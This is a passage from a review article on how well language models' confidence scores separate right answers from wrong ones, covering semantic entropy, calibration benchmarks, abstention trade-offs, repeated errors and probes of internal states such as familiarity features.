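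Semantic entropy can exceed 1, and a high value means doubt, so it can't be read directly as a confidence. A system needs a threshold or a fitted curve to use it. It also describes the question rather than any one answer, a distinction that Kang and colleagues draw between methods in general. The value of 0.90 applies equally to "Vienna", which is right, and "Stockholm", which is wrong. The share of matching answers distinguishes them, at 0.6 for Vienna and 0.1 for Stockholm.

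The method takes a lot of computation, since ten samples require generating ten answers and comparing up to 45 pairs. It also misses errors that the model repeats consistently, and it can overestimate uncertainty when several different answers are correct. Kadavath and colleagues had already found this second problem with a simpler entropy measure that did not group answers by meaning. On programming tasks, that measure became less useful as models got larger, because the larger models often wrote many different correct programs.

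### Comparisons since 2025

Those early studies used models that are now several generations old and rarely compared all the methods on the same questions. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Each model wrote a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the prompt told it to hedge if it was unsure. Tao and colleagues derived three confidences from each response: the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the stated number, and a score for how confident the wording sounded. They removed the stated number before another model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored the wording.

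On average across the models, reading confidence from wording gave the best calibration and discrimination, each roughly 10% better than with the second-best method. Part of this advantage seems to come from the scoring. Small models often failed to follow the instructions, and Llama 4 Maverick tended to assign low confidence to those responses, many of which were wrong. For Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, this produced an AUROC of 0.763 for wording against 0.526 for the stated number. The two methods performed about equally well among models that got at least three quarters of the questions right, and for Grok 3 the number was slightly better, at 0.790 against 0.774. Llama 4 Maverick was also given the question and the explanation, so its scores may partly reflect its own assessment of the answer's plausibility. On average, Tao and colleagues discarded 17% of responses because they could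 not extract an answer or a confidence.

They tested sampled agreement only on Qwen3 models, by drawing ten further answers and counting how many matched the original one. Three sizes show how the methods compare:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 59% | 70% |
| ECE, token probabilities | 0.579 | 0.363 | 0.149 |
| ECE, stated number | 0.663 | 0.320 | 0.228 |
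| ECE, wording | 0.356 | 0.299 | 0.218 |
| ECE, sampled agreement | 0.334 | 0.226 | 0.082 |
| AUROC, token probabilities | 0.570 | 0.572 | 0.688 |
| AUROC, stated number | 0.526 | 0.712 | 0.689 |
| AUROC, wording | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.705 |
| AUROC, sampled agreement | 0.628 | 0.734 | 0.817 |

Agreement had the lowest calibration error at every model size. At 8 billion parameters, it was no better than the wording at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, but at 32 billion it was clearly better.

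The models' stated confidence also barely reflected how often they were wrong. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, Qwen3-0.6B stated an average confidence of about 91% while getting a quarter of the questions right, and Qwen3-32B stated about 92% while getting 70% right.

When confidence was judged from the model's wording, AUROC was more than 10% higher in maths, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology, where answers depend more on recall. This is discouraging for closed-book questions, which also depend on recall.

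*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, maths word problems and programming, using five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The two best methods overall were again based on agreement, measuring how similar the sampled answers were to one another without sorting them into strict groups. However, the ranking of the methods varied with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering.

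### When the model reasons first

Reasoning changes what the token probabilities measure. Once a model has written "10 minus 3 leaves 7", the probability that its final answer will be 7 is close to 1, whether or not subtraction was the right step.

*On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes such probabilities as saturated and finds that pooling them over the whole reasoning text gives a more reliable signal. Ma and colleagues describe nearly the same experiments, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of maths word problems.

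The saturation can be nearly complete. In their tests, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode got 19.0% of the problems wrong on GSMHard, the hardest of the three sets, and the ECE of its answer tokens was 0.190. The two figures match because the model's confidence was practically 100% on every answer, right or wrong.

Averaging the model's confidence over the full response, including the reasoning, gave a lower ECE than averaging over only the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and test. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, an easier test, it reduced ECE from 0.166 to 0.053. Ma and colleagues also tracked the average as the response got longer. It was similar at first for responses that would end in right and wrong answers, then tended to rise in the right ones and fall in the wrong ones, with no single token revealing the error.

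Pooling was much less effective on hard problems. On GSMHard, where Llama-3.1-8B got 35% right, the ECE was 0.457 with an ordinary average and 0.320 with the geometric mean. The lowest ECE, 0.152, came from rerunning the answer tokens with random parts of the network switched off and measuring how much the predictions changed. This method required several extra passes and used a setting tuned on 100 graded problems from the same set, an advantage the other uncorrected scores did not have.

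Graded problems can also help correct the scores that take less compute. Ma and colleagues found that 50 problems were often enough to fit a curve that removed much of the calibration error. But a curve fitted to one model may not suit another. Applying a curve fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K to Llama-3.1-8B raised Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) on the same test by 0.458.

### When the question is the problem

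All these methods produce one number, but a model can be unsure for different reasons. Kang and colleagues use the standard distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and would shrink with better training, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data or the question and would remain. A model should search only when it lacks knowledge, and should ask for clarification when the question is ambiguous. A question with several good answers needs no special treatment.

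Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 sets of three related questions to separate these cases. The first question in each set has a single correct answer. The second has more than one, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a detail needed to answer it. They then tested 16 methods, not including P(True), on GPT-4.1 and four open models, none of them reasoning models.

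Their measure removes the least confident answers first, up to 75% of them, and tracks the quality of the rest. A score of 1 means that the method removes answers in the ideal order, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. The averages over the five models were:

| Method | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer and ambiguous, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
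| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Every method did worse when missing knowledge was not the only cause of uncertainty. For example, a model that knows several valid answers to a question can look unsure. If it names each of the two Civil War factions half the time, its semantic entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, although it is never wrong. With N equally likely valid answers, the entropy is ln N and each answer has a probability of only 1/N.

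Ambiguity has the opposite effect. The models looked more confident on ambiguous questions than on questions they simply got wrong, because they almost never asked for clarification and instead chose one interpretation, which they often repeated across samples. Goloburda and colleagues counted any answer that assumed one interpretation as an error.

Scores for stated confidence varied most between models. On questions with a single answer, it scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1 but 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B. Semantic entropy was barely better than the probability of a single answer, even in the setting that suits it best. The case for drawing ten samples is therefore weaker than the Qwen3 results suggest, although the two studies used different models, questions and measures.

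*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can report why they are unsure. The researchers gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and told them to answer each one, label it as lacking a definite answer, or label it as beyond their ability. They scored each label with F1, which combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its labels that are right. On questions that require knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72% for identifying questions that lack a definite answer but 29% for identifying those beyond its ability. Qwen3-8B without reasoning scored 70% and 4%, and GPT-4o scored 78% and 67%.

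A typical mistake was to label a clear question as vague or impossible to verify. For example, one question was about which phrase an editor had removed from Wikipedia's article on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't give it often labeled the question this way. A system that relied on this label would ask the user to rephrase the question when it should have run a search.

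### Long answers

Most of this research uses questions with short answers, though Kang and colleagues consider long answers more important in practice.

A single confidence score for a long answer is of little use. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole text is right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A model that abstained whenever its confidence was below 50% would withhold the entire biography, although on average 19 of the 20 claims would be right. The model needs a confidence score for each claim to flag or remove only the doubtful ones.

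The methods for short answers do not transfer directly to longer texts. A sentence's token probabilities also reflect its style and the order of its facts. Ten sampled biographies of the same person would almost never have the same overall meaning, because each would include different facts. Ma and colleagues studied probabilities pooled over long reasoning texts, but these predict whether one final number is right, not which steps are wrong.

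Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to this problem in 2024. A language model splits the text into factual claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. The original model answers each question several times, and the claim's score is the average semantic entropy over its questions. With 20 claims, two questions per claim and ten answers per question, checking one biography takes 400 short generations.

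The result also depends on how well the text divides into claims. "He moved there in 1905" can't be checked as a separate claim unless the person and the place are named. A question written from a claim may also have several correct answers, in which case high entropy doesn't indicate an error. If the biography mixes up two people with the same name, a question that repeats the mistaken description may lead the model to the same wrong answer every time.

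## How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

In the hypothetical comparison of two calibrated models above, Model B eliminated 35 of its 40 errors but also lost a quarter of its correct answers. Yona and colleagues estimated how many correct answers would be lost in the same trade using real models' confidence signals, and concluded that the loss is usually too large.

They argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly because they know more facts, and much less because they have got better at recognising which facts they know. They also conjecture that models may never be able to separate their correct answers from their errors perfectly, so they want models to express doubt when giving doubtful answers instead of withholding them.

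Yona and colleagues rely mainly on a survey of published AUROC values. On realistic factual questions, most values fell between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies, which are closest to the obscure facts that concern Yona and colleagues.

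### What it costs to remove errors

An AUROC of 0.79 means that a correct answer outranks a wrong one about four times in five. To find out what such a figure is worth in practice, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, and drew a confidence score for each from a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The scores of correct answers leaned towards 1 and those of wrong answers towards 0, with a large overlap. With the parameters they chose, a threshold t keeps these shares:

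correct answers kept = 1 − t^1.8

wrong answers kept = (1 − t)^1.3

They then recalibrated the scores by fitting a rising step curve to the observed success rates, so that any remaining trade-off would come from the overlap and not from poor calibration. To draw the trade-off curve, they moved the threshold from 0 to 1 and recorded the shares of questions answered correctly and wrongly at each point.

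Cutting errors from 25% of questions to 5% means removing four out of five wrong answers. By the formulas, this takes a cutoff at a raw score of about 0.71, which also removes 54% of the correct answers. Yona and colleagues report a 52% loss in their random sample, which has an AUROC of 0.71. They put the loss at about 28% for an AUROC of 0.85, and below 5% only for an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 1,000 questions, the simulated model starts with 750 correct and 250 wrong answers and ends with 360 correct answers, 50 wrong ones and 590 abstentions. About 12% of the answers it still gives are wrong. To get 95% of those answers right, it would have to give up far more answers.

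The table gives estimates of how much more. Its last two columns assume that the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the stated AUROC. The starting error rate is again 25%.

| AUROC | Correct answers lost, as reported by Yona and colleagues | Bell curves, errors cut to 5% of questions | Bell curves, errors cut to 5% of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
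| 0.71 | 52% | 52% | 94% |
| 0.85 | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| 0.95 | under 5% | 7% | 11% |

The reported losses of correct answers barely change when bell curves replace the beta distributions, but other shapes can give quite different results. Model B had an AUROC of 0.81 and lost 25% of its correct answers, whereas with bell curves and the same AUROC, the loss would be 46% for the same cut in errors. Yona and colleagues ask researchers to publish the whole trade-off curve because a single AUROC doesn't show how many correct answers are lost at a particular threshold.

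### The empty corner of SimpleQA Verified

Yona and colleagues also plotted the results of released models on SimpleQA Verified, a 2025 set of short factual questions that Yona helped to compile. The plot compares the share of all questions a model got right with its selective accuracy. The two are equal for a model that never abstains, which puts it on the diagonal, and most leading models were close to that line. The models that reached a higher selective accuracy did so by abstaining a lot, and they gave fewer correct answers overall. No model came near the top right corner, which would mean answering almost every question and almost always being right.

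Yona and colleagues attribute the empty corner to poor discrimination. The corner is weaker evidence of this than the survey, because a model also needs a lot of knowledge to reach it. A model that knew 40% of the answers, and recognised exactly which ones, would have perfect selective accuracy but still get only 40% of the questions right. The plot also has only one point per model, so it can't show whether a cautious model withheld correct answers because its confidence didn't reliably separate them from wrong ones or because its developer had trained it to decline too readily.

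### Errors that a model repeats

An average AUROC can also hide the errors that matter most. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that most uncertainty methods measure how tightly a model's answers cluster. Semantic entropy does this explicitly by sorting answers into groups. Graph-based methods score the similarity of every pair of answers and use the scores to estimate the number of distinct meanings. Both methods therefore rate a model as certain when it gives the same wrong answer ten times.

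Chen and colleagues add that the scores depend on arbitrary settings such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into sampling. At temperatures near zero, the samples are all the same, so we can't use their agreement to identify wrong answers.

They also found that the methods disagree about which answers are doubtful. For Qwen2.5-32B on one set of school science questions, they listed the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. They compared these lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

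| Methods compared | Jaccard similarity | Share of each list that is also on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 15% |
| Semantic entropy and a graph-based method | 0.134 | 24% |
| Graph-based method and P(True) | 0.224 | 37% |
| Two lists drawn at random | 0.053 | 10% |

Semantic entropy and P(True) agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. This result comes from one model and one dataset, but it is evidence against the claim that the methods all measure the same thing. If they did, they should flag much the same questions.

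Chen and colleagues' clustering claim is weakest for P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. They concede that P(True) doesn't compare several answers, but call it clustering because the network's internal states fall into separate groups for high and low values of P(True). The network computes P(True) from those states, so they would have to differ even if the model's estimates were poor.

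In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and separated the errors it repeated every time from those that varied. They measured how well several methods could tell each kind of error from correct answers. The ranges below cover four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, tested on trivia and school science questions.

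| Method | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to fail here, because Tan and colleagues selected the repeated errors for their lack of disagreement. P(True) also did worse on repeated errors, but it stayed above chance in all eight tests, so it can still help detect them. It isn't dependable, though. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) on questions about tables. For a Gemini model, P(True) scored 0.507 and stated confidence scored 0.812.

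Chen and colleagues make an exception for classifiers trained on graded answers, because the grades add information about the world. Tan and colleagues' results only partly support this exception. Their classifiers also lost accuracy on repeated errors, and when they trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC on those errors was 0.69 to 0.79. Using a second model helped more. Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time on some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B did the same on only 9.6% of them. Adding a classifier trained on another model's internal states raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

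Larger models seem to have the same problem. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer as models got larger, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Agreement may still become a better guide to correctness overall, as it did in Tao and colleagues' Qwen3 tests, but the errors it misses would make up a growing share of those that remain.

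### What lowers or raises a measured AUROC

The figures of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues single out come from studies published in 2024 and 2025. These studies used different methods and tasks, with models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so the range is not a fixed property of language models. P(IK), an estimate that Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to produce, had already slightly exceeded it on trivia in 2022.

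Grading errors also pull AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose that a share α of the answers marked right are really wrong, that a share β of those marked wrong are really right, and that these slips are unrelated to the model's confidence. Then

measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − ½)

Moon's rule-based grader erred on about 16% of replies and the model grader on about 3%. A model that answers a quarter of questions wrong but has perfect discrimination would score only 0.79 with the first grader and 0.95 with the second. Grading errors may therefore explain part of the apparent ceiling. How much they explain is unclear, because real grading errors may well be related to confidence, and could then raise or lower the score.

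Lucky guesses have a similar effect in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, guesses at random among four options on the other 40, and gives all its guesses the same lower confidence. On average, 10 of the guesses will be right, and nothing in the model could distinguish them from the 30 that are wrong, so its AUROC would be 0.93 rather than 1.

Other features of a test can make discrimination look better than it is. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with ten answers to each of two questions. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten get a confidence of 1. Only one answer to the hard question is right, and all ten get 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over the twenty answers but 0.5 within each question. Spotting the hard question is enough to decide whether to abstain, but it does not help choose between two answers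 to the same question. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) notes that trained detectors' scores can also be inflated when the same questions appear in both training and test data.

A survey of existing methods does not establish a limit on future ones. The impossibility theorems that Yona and colleagues cite put no upper bound on AUROC. Some researchers believe that models encode whether a statement is true and that better methods could extract this information. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists for every rare fact, but they present their limit as a conjecture, including in the ICML 2026 version of their paper.

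### Higher figures in late 2026

Several studies from the second half of 2026 report better discrimination, mostly on tasks easier than recalling an obscure fact. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 "decision models", which choose from a list of options and give a probability for each, but don't write text. On 1,273 four-option medical exam questions, their AUROCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.90.

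GPT-6 Luna Decisions, one of these models, gave 1,134 correct answers and 137 wrong ones. Keeping only the answers with a probability of at least 0.90 would leave 953 correct and 26 wrong. This would remove 81% of the errors and 16% of the correct answers, whereas removing nearly the same share of errors in the simulation also removed 52% of the correct answers. The same threshold worked less well for other models. For example, 12.8% of the answers that Solar Decide Flash rated at 0.90 or higher were wrong.

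*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, for an extra output trained to predict whether an answer is correct. Across all test answers, most of them from SQuAD, 81% were correct. A threshold of 0.5 kept 76% of the correct answers and raised accuracy to 95% among the answers kept. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, the AUROC was about 0.6, but with only 164 answers the true value could be between 0.5 and 0.7.

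Very accurate models are hard to assess because they make few errors. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Luna made only four errors in each language version of a specialist examination, too few to estimate an AUROC. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5, but this was a pilot study with 108 trials. In the same study, GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.873, higher than the more accurate GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 0.786.

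Results on closed-book questions remain much more mixed. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) report an AUROC of 0.63 when they asked GPT-4.1 about its own answers on SimpleQA, the predecessor of SimpleQA Verified. A classifier that also used the model's performance on similar questions raised this to about 0.78. On easier school science questions, AUROC was about 0.90. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports an even wider spread for a trained detector on a single model, Gemma 3 4B. The detector scored 0.974 on biomedical questions, 0.811 on trivia and 0.628 on questions that people had typed into a search engine. The biomedical score is above the 0.95 that Yona and colleagues considered out of reach for existing methods, but it evidently doesn't carry over to other questions.

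Giving models their past results helps on other tasks too. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, gave four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a record of their graded attempts at similar tasks. On reasoning tasks, programming and questions about images, the AUROC of the resulting confidence scores matched or beat that of agreement among ten sampled answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. Because the gain comes from this external record, it doesn't show that the models became better at judging their answers unaided.

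### Do newer models know their limits better?

A survey of AUROC values can't settle whether progress came from knowledge and not from self-knowledge, because that claim is about change over time. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compared successive models on the same questions. It asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.81.

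Two model families improved a lot, for different reasons. AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. Cacioli examined the 321 questions that Gemma 3 got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 answered 83% of them correctly but was nearly as confident as Gemma 3 on the rest. It improved mostly by making fewer of these errors, as Yona and colleagues would predict.

The AUROC of Anthropic's Claude Opus rose from 0.708 in version 4.1 to 0.798 in version 4.5. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of the 80 confident errors made by 4.1, but on the remaining errors its average confidence was 81, down from 89. This looks like a real gain in self-knowledge, although confidence fell about as much on the errors it corrected, so some of the change may be greater caution in general. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were more accurate than 4.5, but their AUROCs were about the same, at 0.806 and 0.792.

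Other comparisons over time are small or cover older models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) found that the newer model scored higher on a behavioural measure of honesty about its knowledge in all four pairs that could be compared. Four pairs are too few to reach the usual standard of statistical significance, even when all four agree. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) found that AUROC rose from near chance at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.78 at 7 billion, but only to 0.81 at 72 billion. Models trained to reason at length did no better.

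Training a model to abstain could in principle improve its discrimination directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, checked whether it does by splitting the error rate among a model's answers into parts:

error rate = r₀/c − G − ((1 − c)/c) × D

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and c is coverage. G is the number of errors that training corrects minus the number it introduces, as a share of the questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong, so it measures how well the method chooses when to abstain. If the original model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and the method withholds 25 answers of which 20 would have been wrong, then D is 0.8. If G is zero, the error rate is 0.40 − 0.27, or 13%, which matches the 10 errors left among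 75 answers.

They applied this to TruthRL, a method that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not abstentions, with three models and three sets of factual questions. They compared each trained model with its original at the same coverage, making the original abstain when its confidence fell below a threshold. D averaged 84.3% for the trained models. For the originals, it averaged 59% with token probabilities as the confidence measure and 84.6% with semantic entropy, so the trained models were no better than the originals using semantic entropy at choosing which questions to decline. The trained models' remaining advantage came from G, which averaged 5%, because they had learned to answer more questions correctly.

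## What the network's internal states reveal

Tan and colleagues' classifiers caught many repeated errors that semantic entropy missed, because they use the network's internal states instead of comparing its answers. A network may therefore contain information about its errors that does not appear in its output. If so, most confidence measures are poor at separating right answers from wrong ones partly because they miss this information, and better measures could use more of it.

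### How a probe works

As a network processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from such a list whether an answer is right. To build one, researchers collect a model's answers to a few thousand questions, grade them, and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They then fit one weight to each number in the list. In the simple linear version that *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses as a baseline,

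P(answer is wrong) = σ(w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_d u_d)

where u is the hidden state, w holds the fitted weights, and the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself doesn't change. If the chosen token is the last one of the question, the probe makes its prediction before the model answers. A later token lets it take the answer into account.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports that probes reached AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while methods based on sampling reached at most 0.541. The gap is suspiciously wide, because semantic entropy, which is also based on sampling, averaged 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. Some of the benchmarks supply ready-made true and false statements, so the probes may have learned differences in how the two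 are worded. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of errors on financial questions, warns that reported progress in detecting hallucinations is highly sensitive to such quirks.

A high probe score shows that the hidden state contains information that correlates with correctness on the questions tested. That information might concern something other than truth. If most wrong answers are about obscure people, for example, a probe that detects obscurity will score well. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the further point that the model might not use the information when it answers. To show that it does, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it might be in another layer or require a more complex classifier to detect.

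### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Many earlier probes read the last token of a reply. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found a much stronger signal at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table gives AUROCs for two chat models on trivia, on Winobias (sentences that test for gender stereotypes) and on maths problems.

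| | Trivia | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, best output-based score | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B, probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B, probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, best output-based score | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B, probe at end of question | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B, probe at the answer | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

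The probe at the answer won everywhere, but on trivia, the only closed-book test of the three, its lead for Llama was just 0.04.

The probe could achieve these scores by telling hard questions from easy ones. Choosing among answers to the same question is a stricter test, so Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers per question and kept the one the probe rated highest. This raised accuracy on all three tasks, by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave a wrong answer and only occasionally the right one.

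Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition. For one question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one:

K = share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score

K resembles AUROC but is computed within a single question. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internal states gives a higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it was not among them.

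On average, K was 40% higher with a probe than with the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 but only 14% for Llama 3, largely because P(True) already worked well for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Picking the answer with the best probe score raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

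One of their examples shows why such knowledge doesn't automatically help a model abstain. Asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, which gives a perfect K. But it scored them at only 0.465 and 0.080, against 0.065 for the highest-scoring wrong answer, so a system that accepted answers above 0.5 would have rejected all six. Abstention requires scores that are comparable across questions, and K doesn't measure whether they are. The comparison between the probe and the output-based scores also somewhat favours the probe, because only the probe learned from graded answers.

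### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model might also track whether it is familiar with the person or thing in the question, which is simpler than tracking truth. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a signal in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) using sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the space of hidden states and often has a recognisable meaning.

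Researchers prompted Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, certain internal features were active almost exclusively on known entities, and others on unknown ones. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to a nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

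Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these features. When they added the "unknown" feature to the hidden states, the small chat model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also refused to answer a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. When they added the "known" feature, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The "unknown" feature also reduced later layers' attention to the entity's name, which the model relies on to carry facts about the entity to the point where it writes its answer.

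The features came from the base model, yet they controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have linked refusal to a familiarity signal that pretraining had already produced. However, the effects were weaker in larger models, and the changes were about twice the size of the hidden state. Random features of the same strength served as a control.

#### The default refusal in Claude

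Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they summarise in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). It works as follows:

1. A question from a user activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards declining. Refusal is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, activates "unknown name" features that reinforce this default, and Claude says it doesn't know.
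3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that suppress the "can't answer" features.
4. With the default switched off, other features that link Jordan to his sport determine the answer, "basketball".

To test this account, the researchers artificially activated the "known" features while asking Claude about Batkin. Claude then answered quite consistently that he plays chess.

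The same thing can happen without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the question depended on a particular fact about him and the model had no suitable paper to retrieve. The model still had to produce some text, and a famous paper from his field was a likely continuation.

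This explanation is convincing for a few hand-picked cases, but it doesn't show what share of Claude's errors arise this way. The tracing method also captures only part of the computation. It doesn't explain why the model attends to some words and not others, and Ferrando and colleagues found one of their effects in the model's attention.

### Whether confidence controls abstention

Recognising a name is not the same as estimating the chance of being right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an estimate controls whether GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B abstain. All four phases of their experiment were based on 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice.

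In phase 1, the models picked one of four answers. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probability of the chosen option, calibrated on 1,000 other questions. They separately asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct.

Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain, and GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. GPT-4o's confidence in phase 1 predicted these abstentions about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily Wikipedia could supply relevant text. The model was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

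Phase 3 was the causal test. It covered 500 questions and used only Gemma, because it required access to hidden states. Kumaran and colleagues took the average hidden state from 25 high-confidence answers and subtracted from it the average from 25 low-confidence answers. Adding the resulting vector in the middle layers should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make the model less confident. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, on 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The changes were at most 6% of the size of the hidden state, much smaller than those Ferrando and colleagues made.

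In phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and their confidence from phase 1 still predicted when they would abstain. They did not follow the threshold exactly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of 46%. Gemma mostly did not follow the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

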